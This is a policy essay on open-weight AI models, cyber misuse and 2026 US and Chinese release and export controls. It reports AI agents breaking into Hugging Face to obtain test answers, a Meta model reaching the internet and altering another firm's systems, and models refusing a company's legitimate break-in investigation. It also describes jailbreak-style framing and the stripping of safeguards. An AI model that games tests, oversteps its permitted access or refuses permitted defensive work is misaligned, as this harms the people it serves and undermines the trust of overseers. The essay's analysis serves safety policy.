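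The evidence therefore shows only the minimum that attackers have done with each kind of model. People have used both in real attacks, and at least one group found DeepSeek useful enough to run a large campaign mainly on it. RUSI's judgement reasonably describes what was public in September 2026, but it doesn't establish that criminals prefer closed models or that open ones add little risk. The bias also doesn't show that there are many hidden attacks with self-hosted models, because there would be equally little evidence if very few people were carrying out such attacks.

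CrowdStrike told Kapko that it had seen roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in the first 30 days of October, an increase of 180%. The figures don't separate open from closed models. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, since investigators who know the traces ARTEX leaves can search for them.

Incident responders could help by recording the model and its host whenever they recover an attacker's files, and by stating when they cannot determine either. Reports from companies that host open models would provide some of the missing information. Neither source would show how often people misuse a model on their own machines without being caught.

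### Hugging Face investigates with GLM-5.2

Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer, said the OpenAI closed-model agents behind the July 2026 break-in were looking for the answers to the security tests OpenAI was giving them. He compared them to a student who breaks into a teacher's laptop before an exam (quoted in Ibrahim, *Switzerland’s Open AI Model Could Help Guard The Web*).

Hugging Face used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 to investigate the intrusion after leading American models had refused the work, according to a Reuters report on CNA. Tunstall also valued being able to keep the sensitive data in-house. Records of an intrusion can contain passwords, customer information and details of weaknesses the company has not yet fixed.

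Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, concluded that defenders everywhere "need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones". Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, argued that safety rules put legitimate defenders at a disadvantage if they restrict those defenders while attackers still have capable models. The campaigns with DeepSeek support his premise that attackers still have such models. A company under attack also has little time to find an alternative when a model refuses.

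Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, instead thought American companies should keep their safeguards but give suitable users controlled access to stronger abilities. OpenAI did something similar, announcing on 21 July that it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. Such an arrangement can help identified defenders without giving everyone the same abilities, and the provider can withdraw access from anyone who misuses it.

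Trusted access could probably have met much of Hugging Face's need if the company had obtained it before the attack, but it arrived after staff had turned to GLM-5.2. A well-known technology company can expect a quick response from OpenAI, but a small firm or a hospital might not know it needs to apply until an attack is under way. The provider also has to verify each applicant, because attackers have tricked models by presenting intrusions as defensive work.

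Even with prompt approval, Hugging Face would have had to send evidence of the intrusion to an outside company, in this case the one whose agents had caused it. A provider could offer strict limits on how it stores and uses such data, but an investigator might still prefer a model on a machine they control.

Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 doesn't show that defenders generally need the strongest model to be open. The company used it to analyse an attack that had already happened, and there is no public comparison of its results with those of a closed model without the refusals. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models, just as OpenAI has one in customers who use its own service.

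Smaller models may be enough for some defensive work. Andrei Kucharavy, who leads security for the open Swiss model Apertus, told Ibrahim that the model can find vulnerabilities, suggest repairs and reconstruct an incident from logs, though it was not designed for cybersecurity and still has considerable limitations. A company could prepare such a model before an emergency and also apply for trusted access to a stronger closed one, so that it has a fallback if the provider refuses a request or its own model proves too weak.

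## July to September 2026: the American dispute over restricting releases

In July 2026, while Hugging Face was using a Chinese open model to investigate its break-in, officials in Washington were considering whether to stop American companies from using such models. The argument soon widened from Chinese models to open weights in general, and to what developers should have to show before publishing them.

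### From Kimi K3 to the industry letter

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and stopped accepting new subscriptions within days because demand was so high, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reports that the White House accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build the model. Moonshot said the model's gains came from design changes, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

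On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that the United States had no detailed standards yet.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, then led an open letter against restrictions, dated 24 July. Fierce Network counted 77 signatories a few days later. The latest version, Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 273 companies, investors and non-profits. They include Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Hugging Face, DoorDash, CrowdStrike and the makers of Ollama and OpenClaw, but not Anthropic. The letter asks policymakers to pay for computing and shared training data, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

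On 27 July Moonshot published the weights, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He proposed three other measures: keeping powerful chips out of China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

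The letter and the reply both reject a ban and support targeted action against unlawful distillation. They disagree mainly about when the government should act. The letter favours protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Nobody can recall weights once they are released, so a government that waits for harm to occur cannot undo the release that caused it.

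### Who would profit

Closed developers sell access to their models, and cheap Chinese alternatives put pressure on their prices. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. The limits on chips and distillation that Amodei proposed would slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals, though he denied that he wanted to protect the company from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape safety rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

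The letter's supporters had as much at stake. Zhou (2026) explains in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Nvidia gains when more organisations run their own models, because they need chips to do it. Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that develops open-weight models. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. Many other signatories build products on open models and would pay more without them.

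OpenAI had interests on both sides, since it sells closed models and publishes open ones. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google signed late, which left Anthropic alone in defending a business model all three depend on. This is a reason to discount claims a company makes without evidence, though it doesn't show whose arguments are right.

### A release nobody can undo

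The letter concedes Amodei's most basic objection, that developers lose control of published weights, but argues that closed models carry their own risk. If a few companies run all the most capable models, each company is a single point of failure, and outsiders may not notice when a model misbehaves or somebody breaks in. The signatories had a recent example, because OpenAI's closed-model agents had broken into Hugging Face less than two weeks before the letter's date.

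Concentration is a serious problem, but a government can reduce it later, for example through competition law or by funding public alternatives. It can't retrieve a file that thousands of people have copied. When the danger is uncertain, this difference is a reason to be more cautious about the release.

The caution need only apply to a few models. The letter recommends efficient, specialised models for most tasks and the largest models only for the hardest problems, so a rule that delayed two or three of the most dangerous releases each year would leave most of its economic case intact. But as ordinary models became more capable, a fixed threshold would start to cover models that small companies rely on.

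### Inspection and monitoring

The letter compares open weights to open-source software, where many people can find faults the authors missed. It predicts that a wide community of researchers will examine how models behave and develop safeguards. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". The government tests in July support this view. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but Moonshot's hosting limited what the two governments could test on Kimi K3 before its weights were public.

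The comparison with software is weaker for repairs. A programmer who finds a flaw in open-source code can correct the faulty line and publish an update, but a researcher who finds that a model obeys a certain kind of planted instruction usually can't identify the weights responsible. The developer may be able to train a better version, but an attacker can keep the old one.

Inspection also can't replace monitoring, because it helps outside researchers learn what a model might do, but seeing what a particular customer is doing with it takes a provider's records. Research on DeepSeek's weights would not have revealed that Vapor Panda was using a DeepSeek model against foreign ministries. Amodei rejects only the claim that open weights *necessarily* make safeguards easier to develop. The evidence so far supports him, since other researchers have broken every built-in safeguard they have seriously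 attacked in published weights.

### Attackers and defenders

The letter argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Hugging Face's investigation of its own break-in is the best evidence for this.

Amodei thinks open access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes years, and the same model would not shorten that to days. Zhang makes a similar argument about cybersecurity. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to guard against all of them, and AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust in the systems attackers most want to reach. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards expecting attackers to have the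 advantage, at least in the short term.

The letter's argument is therefore stronger for hacking than for biology, because a company can use a model to find and repair its own flaws. But the company benefits most if it gets the model before attackers do. Several months of trusted access before the weights became public would give defenders the comparable models the letter says they need, and time to use them, provided small firms could get access too.

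### What Chinese releases change

According to the letter, restrictions could drive innovation overseas. Other opponents of restrictions argue that American restraint achieves nothing while Chinese developers publish the most capable open models. Amodei accepts part of this argument, saying that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not stop attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

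This is a good argument against holding back an American model weaker than Kimi K3, but a poor one for publishing a much stronger model, because that release would itself give attackers a more capable model to download. In July the leading American closed models were far ahead of Kimi K3 in the government tests, so publishing the weights of any of them would have added considerable risk whatever China did.

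China may also become more restrictive. A draft Chinese rule would control exports of the weights of some very large or high-ranking models, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. But the draft provides for simpler licensing of open-source technology and exempts anything already public.

### What the White House framework covers

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order behind the government's testing framework. It tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order says it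 does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval.

The order doesn't mention open or closed weights, and its text alone would allow the NSA to designate any sufficiently capable model, including one from China. The framework that agencies designed under the order excludes open models. The White House presented this framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still secret on 13 October.

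People briefed on the White House meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either of the last two conditions. They also said the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that open models are excluded "at least for now". The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told companies Chinese open models would not be tested.

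American and Chinese open models therefore both appear to fall outside the framework. Several news organisations report this, but all rely on unnamed sources. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies on 4 August that they might add open models to the framework.

The reported disclaimer covers open models only after their weights are released. Moonshot ran Kimi K3 on a hosted service for 11 days before releasing its weights. If an American company did the same, its model would be closed during that period, and outsiders can't tell without the text whether the government would expect to test it.

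Supporters of both parties have criticised the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that the government might have good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could otherwise train models to pass it. But he saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers feared customers would come to prefer closed models with apparent government approval, the opposite of what MacCarthy and other critics of the exclusion feared.

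### Whether to include open models

One practical argument for the exclusion is that the framework depends on cooperation, and companies cooperate because they want good relations with the US government. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours.

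Neither point justifies exempting Meta or Reflection AI. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, uses Meta as his example. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a configuration mistake and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that publishing the weights is no reason to test the model less thoroughly.

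If anything, it is a reason to test the model more thoroughly, because a test before release is the last chance to stop a fault from spreading. The exclusion also lets a developer avoid review by publishing the weights, although few companies would give away an expensive model for that reason alone.

A common objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, but a closed model's provider can detect and block some of those attempts. A better reply is that testers should remove the open model's safeguards themselves and measure what the model can still do.

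Including Chinese models would require a different procedure. The government can't expect Moonshot to submit a model voluntarily, but it can test the hosted service as soon as it opens, as it did with Kimi K3, and then test the weights. Publishing the results would help American companies decide whether to use the model and how tightly to contain it. MacCarthy would go further and make compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the American market, which he thinks would also give the United States leverage in talks with China.

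### Four release policies

Suppose an American developer wants to publish the weights of a model that performs as Kimi K3 did in July. The model occasionally completes an attack on a small, weakly defended network but can't develop the most powerful browser exploits. The outcome depends on the policy.

| Policy | Who decides | On what evidence | Modified copies | After a similar foreign release |
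|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | Developer | Whatever tests it chooses to run | Nobody has to test them | The developer can more easily justify its own release |
| Mandatory testing | Developer, unless the law lets the tester delay release | Required tests of dangerous abilities and behaviour | The test covers them only if it includes fine-tuning | An agency can test the foreign model but not delay it |
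| Conditional release | Developer, within limits that outside evaluators set and the government enforces | Evidence that the risks are manageable at the proposed level of openness | The evidence has to account for them | The case for holding back the domestic model weakens |
| Ban above a threshold | Legislature or agency | A measured level of ability | The ban has to cover derivatives too | Domestic hubs and clouds can remove it, but foreign copies remain |

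With **no special rule**, the developer could publish the weights the same afternoon, subject to general law and the disclosure duties in states such as California. This policy avoids delay and costs small developers nothing, but it lets the least cautious company determine what the public can download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, because the two have no common standard. It also notes that Meta published its most advanced open models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. A foreign release would put further pressure on American companies to be less cautious.

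**Mandatory testing before release.** Amodei would require tests of every sufficiently capable model for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks (that the model pursues aims its developer didn't intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The president probably can't impose this alone. Just Security argues that a compulsory permit system would need either an existing legal basis, which the June order doesn't cite, or a new act of Congress. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes, however, that the order already provides for a benchmark that such a system could use. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) argues that the existing framework is voluntary only in name.

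Testing a model protects people only if a bad result has consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI and found that it would not let CAISI block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If the model was open, the public could already have its weights when the results arrived.

Testing the hypothetical American model would therefore help most if the agency could delay the model's release until it had the results. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be fully effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons.

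Özcan and colleagues propose conditional release, with tiers of access that depend on demonstrated safety. Before publishing the weights, a developer would have to provide credible evidence that it could effectively reduce the risks. Safety institutes and outside experts would define the thresholds, and governments would enforce them. Özcan and colleagues also warn against treating all open models alike. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others.

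The developer in the example might first offer the model as a hosted service with monitoring, then give the weights to vetted defenders and researchers under contract, and publish the weights once software makers had fixed the flaws the model could find. This resembles OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, but moving to the next stage would depend on evidence of safety as well as time. The contracts could limit what early recipients do with modified copies. The policy would fail if a recipient leaked the weights, as somebody did with LLaMA.

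Setting the standard of proof is the hardest part. Zhang quotes Anthropic's admission that, even for its closed model Claude Opus 4.6, a "clear rule-out" of the next level of danger might soon be difficult or impossible. If regulators required proof that a model was safe, they could in effect ban every capable open model. A more workable standard would require the developer to test for specified threats and show that the remaining risk was below an agreed limit.

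Holding back an American model would be harder to justify if an equally capable Chinese model were already available, because doing so would prevent little additional harm and would push users toward the Chinese model. To keep risk from building up in small steps, regulators could also set an absolute limit, above which a foreign release would not justify a domestic one.

None of the main participants in the July dispute proposed a ban on releasing models above a fixed capability threshold. The White House was reportedly considering bans on particular Chinese models, and MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail a safety assessment. A fixed threshold would be simpler than either, and developers would know in advance what they could publish. It would also prevent irreversible releases without requiring anyone to predict exactly how people would misuse the model.

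Critics object that banned weights would spread anyway and that only law-abiding companies would lose them. MacCarthy replies that people usually get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented machines, and that American law can reach many of the companies providing these services. His reply is strongest for models the size of Kimi K3, which few people can run without a data centre. It will weaken if developers fit the same abilities into models that run on a laptop. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks restrictions on access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers.

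A ban would also have to cover modified copies, or someone could publish a banned model under another name after a little fine-tuning. It might have to be as broad as a US Senate defence bill on military use of Chinese models, which, as Zhou describes it, covers models substantially derived from restricted ones by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. Investigators can identify a lightly altered copy by comparing weights, but distillation is much harder to prove.

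The threshold also requires accurate measurement. Suppose the law prohibited the release of any model that completed AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" in at least three of ten runs. A model that really succeeds 40% of the time would complete two runs or fewer, and so pass, with a probability of

0.6^10 + 10 × 0.4 × 0.6^9 + 45 × 0.4^2 × 0.6^8 ≈ 17%.

With 100 runs and the same 30% limit, the probability falls below 2%. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 100 runs would cost about $4,600, which an agency could easily afford. The agency would also have to prevent developers from resubmitting slightly different versions until one passed.

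The developer in the example could publish its model under this limit, because Kimi K3 completed only one run in ten. A ban on any model that completes the range at all would prevent the release. The choice between these limits depends on how much damage attacks on poorly defended firms would cause, which a test on a simulated network can't measure. A limit set in 2026 might seem needlessly strict in 2028 if those firms have better defences by then.

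### What a test should include

Testing only a model's answers to questions would miss most of the risk from an agent. The test should give the model the tools an attacker would have, a good harness and enough attempts. Testers should also remove the model's refusals and fine-tune it for the harmful task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 in July 2026 did not go that far.

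These choices depend on which attacker the tester is considering. Zhang's taxonomy, completed in June 2026 as a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes attackers by six attributes. Testers would record these before the test, much as medical researchers publish a plan before a clinical trial. Otherwise, a developer could make a weak result look reassuring by claiming afterwards that it had been concerned only about amateurs. The two invented attackers below show how the attributes could determine the conditions of a cyber test.

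| Attribute | Small criminal group | Well-funded espionage group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | An altered model and a harness that are free to download | Fine-tuning for intrusion and a purpose-built harness |
| Prior domain knowledge | The agent works without expert help | An expert steps in when the agent stalls |
| Organisational capacity | One operator | A team that runs many agents at once |
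| Operational infrastructure | One rented server | Many servers, and access to the target before the test starts |
| Financial capacity | A few hundred dollars for each target | Millions of dollars for computing |
| Time horizon | A few days | Several months, with repeated attempts |

An agency could run both tests. A model that helps the espionage group but not the criminals might be suitable for release to vetted users. If a model makes the criminals much more effective, far more people could misuse it, and the case for delay is stronger. The profiles also help testers choose a method. A cyber range with no human help represents an attacker who starts the agent and leaves it alone. To measure how much a model helps an attacker who works alongside it, testers need a trial that compares people with and without the model.

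Writing down the attributes can also expose inconsistencies. The well-funded attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss would probably have built a better harness than the simple ones in its tests. If OpenAI had specified the attacker's resources for each part of the test, its reviewers could have caught the mismatch before the work began.

The taxonomy doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable, and Zhang leaves that question and release policy for later work. The taxonomy also covers only deliberate misuse. Checking whether an agent exceeds its instructions requires a different test, in which an ordinary user gives the agent a harmless task in a popular harness with the default settings. Testers could leave a password in an old email or an internet connection open, as if by mistake, and record whether the agent uses it.

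## September to December 2026: controls on export, hosting and investigation

The public has been able to download Kimi K3 since 27 July 2026 and GLM-5.3 since the end of August. The debate over whether to release these models is over, and the remaining question is what governments and companies can still control. To use the models, people still need a source for the weights, machines to run them on and a harness to connect them to tools. An attacker also needs a poorly defended target.

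### What an export order can reach

In June 2026 the US government showed how much control it has over a closed model. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, a second letter on 26 June made an exception for "certain trusted partners", and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards.

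A similar letter would have little effect on an open model. Moonshot AI could switch off its own service, but every downloaded copy of Kimi K3 would keep working. The Biden administration had taken this into account in January 2025, when it introduced export controls on advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that the rule broadly excluded models with published weights. The government rescinded the rule four months later.

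Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only if they target chokepoints, which are things that people need and can get from only a few suppliers. Advanced chips and large data centres qualify, but a file that anyone can copy does not. An older article on Just Security objects to controlling the weights themselves because developers would have to check who every user was, which would end open access, and because the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States.

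An American rule that required a licence to publish weights might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless.

In November, *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examined what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty (a country's control over the technology it depends on). Whether a government could enforce a ban depends heavily on the model's size.

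### Why size matters

To run a model at a reasonable speed, a machine has to hold all its weights in fast memory. The memory needed, in bytes, is roughly

number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8.

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. Nvidia's H200, a widely used data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a typical server with eight of them holds 1,128 gigabytes. Kimi K3 would need at least ten such chips for the weights alone, and more for the text it is processing.

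| Parameters | Memory for the weights at 4 bits | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 10 gigabytes | A good laptop |
| 120 billion | 60 gigabytes | One data-centre chip |
| 1 trillion | 500 gigabytes | Four H200s, half of a typical server |
| 2.8 trillion | 1,400 gigabytes | At least ten H200s, more than one typical server |

In early 2025, chips for running DeepSeek v3 cost about $32,000 each, so ten would cost $320,000, not including the servers. Serving many users or agents at once takes several times as much hardware, and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) puts the cost of running the most capable models at full capacity in the millions of dollars. Most users of a model like Kimi K3 will therefore rent hardware or go to an inference provider, and a government can regulate both kinds of supplier. Users of a 20-billion-parameter model need neither once they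 have downloaded it.

A large model can run on less hardware. Compressing Kimi K3 to 2 bits per weight would shrink it to 700 gigabytes, which fits on one server, but such heavy compression usually makes a model less accurate. A user can also keep the weights in a computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper but much slower. Speed matters for agents because they read so much text. In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens. A machine reading 1,000 tokens a second would take 16 days to process that many, though it could save time by reusing its work on repeated text.

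The largest open models are also not necessarily the best at hacking. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai and DeepSeek both have models near or above one trillion parameters, but none above two trillion. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the open model with the best published results at building exploits, therefore probably fits on a single server. A hobbyist would have trouble running it at home, but an espionage group could buy the hardware.

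Hosting rules may therefore work for some models, but only until developers fit the same abilities into smaller ones. But the largest models may become harder to run privately. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, which would need 2.5 to 5 terabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter.

### Model hubs

A hub such as Hugging Face can remove a model, require users to identify themselves before downloading it, or warn them that somebody has stripped its refusals. These measures affect people who take whatever is easiest to find, including many who would misuse a model only if doing so took no effort.

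Anyone more determined can use a hub in another country or a file-sharing network, as people did with LLaMA in 2023. File size offers little protection, because 1.4 terabytes takes about three hours to download at one gigabit per second.

Removing a popular model would also affect many lawful users who never downloaded the original. National Law Review reports that roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen models. A hub that removed Qwen would have to decide whether to remove those as well, and researchers would lose models they use to study safety. Removing only variants that their creators had altered for intrusion and advertised for that purpose would harm lawful users much less.

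### Inference providers

Many companies run the same open weights and sell access to them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among them. A government could require these companies to check customers' identities, look for signs of an intrusion and keep records.

Organised groups can get around account checks. The US House report of November 2026 describes Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American closed models. If these developers could do this to the largest AI companies, hackers could probably do it to a small host. Hackers can also choose a provider in a country that requires no checks. A customer who buys through a service that forwards requests may be known only to that service.

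The Manhattan Institute notes that competition between hosts pushes their prices toward the cost of computing. Hosts therefore have little profit to spend on monitoring, and customers would bear most of the expense. Customers would also lose some privacy, and a cautious filter might block defenders, as happened when Hugging Face was investigating its break-in.

Lawfare mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A company facing that liability would probably stop hosting them, however well it monitored its customers. A narrower duty to keep records for a fixed period and act on credible reports of misuse would preserve the main advantage of a hosted model, which is that somebody can see what it is doing.

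### Rented computing

A cloud company knows who rents its machines and how many chips they use, even if it never sees their prompts. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on remote access to computing, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. An interim final rule can take effect before the agency considers public comments. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using restricted AI chips through data centres abroad.

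This affects the development of new models more than the use of existing ones. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for months, and a cloud company will notice such an order. Running Kimi K3 takes about ten chips, which looks like an order from an ordinary business. A group can rent that many through a front company or from a cloud provider in another country, or buy them.

The burden on lawful users depends on how many chips a customer can rent before identity checks apply. Renting a machine already requires an account and a means of payment, so confirming the identity of customers who rent ten or more advanced chips would add little work for most of them. A rule that began at one chip would affect students and small start-ups, and it would still not cover a 20-billion-parameter model running on a laptop.

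### Harnesses and network defence

Restricting harnesses is harder than restricting the largest models, because a harness is a small program that runs on any computer. A code-sharing site can remove a harness used mainly for attacks, and its developer can withdraw it, but copies keep circulating, as they did with ARTEX. An attacker can also adapt a general harness or have a coding model write a new one.

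Penetration testers would lose the most from a broad ban, since they use the same tools as attackers but with permission. Removing a harness is still worthwhile when it is popular with beginners, who may not know where else to find one.

Ordinary defences on the target's own network work regardless of which model an attacker uses or where it runs. Other companies can help by sharing the traces that a harness leaves and by blocking servers that direct attacks.

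Attackers can respond by working more slowly, removing the traces or choosing targets that nobody monitors. The targets also have to pay for their own protection, although they did not create the danger, and a hospital with old equipment may not be able to afford it. This is a reason for governments to subsidise basic defences for such organisations, and for developers to warn them before releasing a model that can break into their systems.

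### When restrictions push use out of sight

A common argument against hosting rules is that they move risk instead of reducing it. If inference providers stop offering a model, some of their customers will run it on their own machines, where nobody monitors how they use it.

Suppose 100 criminals use a hosted model and the provider catches 40 of them, so 60 continue undetected. The government then prohibits providers from hosting the model. If 70 of the criminals give up and 30 switch to private machines, the prohibition has halved the number who continue. If only 20 give up, 80 continue and the prohibition has made things worse. In general, a hosting ban reduces undetected misuse only if

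share of criminals who give up > share the provider would have caught.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either share. The calculation also assumes that criminals who are caught don't return under another name. But it shows why the argument is stronger for small models. Criminals can easily move a small model to a laptop, so few would give up. If the model needed ten data-centre chips, many more would probably give up, at least among those without much money. The calculation also shows that a ban is a poor policy where providers already monitor well, and a better one where they don't monitor at all.

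Lawful users would move too, and some would probably leave their servers open to the internet, as many Ollama users already have. Universities and companies in poorer countries might have no alternative, because they can't afford the hardware or the closed models. Requiring providers to check and monitor customers would displace fewer users than a ban and would give investigators records.

### Investigating a model on a private machine

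In September, RUSI argued that Britain should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals use such models routinely. It wants police, policymakers and researchers to establish the relationships, guidance and capabilities they will need beforehand. RUSI accepts that most documented misuse so far has involved closed models, so its argument is based on what it expects to happen. It cites the National Cyber Security Centre's assessment that the spread of open and commercial models will make it easier for more people to attack computer systems.

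The Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Britain's main law in this area, lets officials with the right authorisation obtain records from telecommunications operators, intercept communications and hack into devices. Its definition of a communication includes signals between a person and a thing, so a prompt sent to a hosted model probably qualifies. It is less clear whether every inference provider counts as a telecommunications operator, and many providers are in other countries.

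The practical problem depends on where the model runs:

- An inference provider may hold the suspect's prompts and the agent's replies. Investigators have to ask before the provider deletes them.
- A cloud company that rents out machines can identify the customer and may be able to preserve a copy of the disk, but it usually has no separate record of the prompts.
- When the suspect owns the machine, no company has either. Police have to seize the computer or hack into it, and they need to know whose it is first.

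In the last case, internet companies and the victims still hold records that may lead to a suspect, but these rarely show what he told the agent to do. He could claim that he gave it a harmless task and that it broke into the victim's system by itself. Any transcripts he kept on a seized machine might disprove this.

Guidance would be cheap to issue and would not burden lawful users. Requiring all self-hosters to keep records would remove much of the privacy that makes open models attractive, and criminals would ignore the requirement.

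### China's draft export controls

China could stop the release of new Chinese weights, which would have more effect than anything other governments can do after release. Webster wrote in August that Beijing certainly had this ability but had not yet decided how to balance openness against security. He doubted that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, since China already monitors its internet closely, but thought cyber threats to Chinese interests might. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discusses July reports that the Ministry of Commerce was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about controls on model weights.

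On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of China's catalogue of controlled exports. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, banning the export of 14 and requiring a licence for the other 26. The Ministry of Commerce's questions and answers, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), give two examples from cybersecurity. China would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would require a licence to export technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. The ministry warned that attackers could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems.

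The bans would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents designed for settings such as national defence, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

Other large models would need a licence if they met certain thresholds. ChinaTalk lists three and explains that meeting any one is enough:

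- The developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train the model. No released Chinese model is estimated to have reached this level, and the largest used about a fifth as much.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3.
- The model has "global leading capability", which means that it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

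The Straits Times describes the parameter test more narrowly, as applying only to models also trained on "important data". On either account, the first two thresholds would not cover GLM-5.3 and the DeepSeek models that hackers have used. The third could cover them, but the draft names no organisation to do the ranking, and rankings often differ.

The draft also falls well short of banning open weights. The ministry said it would automatically license open-source AI releases, letting developers export as soon as they file, and would exempt technology that is already public. ChinaTalk points out that this exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

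Companies also would not need an export licence to let foreign customers use a restricted model over the internet, or to supply a lightweight version for personal devices. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would count as an export. The rules therefore favour hosted services over copies that the developer cannot monitor, except where the developer releases the model as open source.

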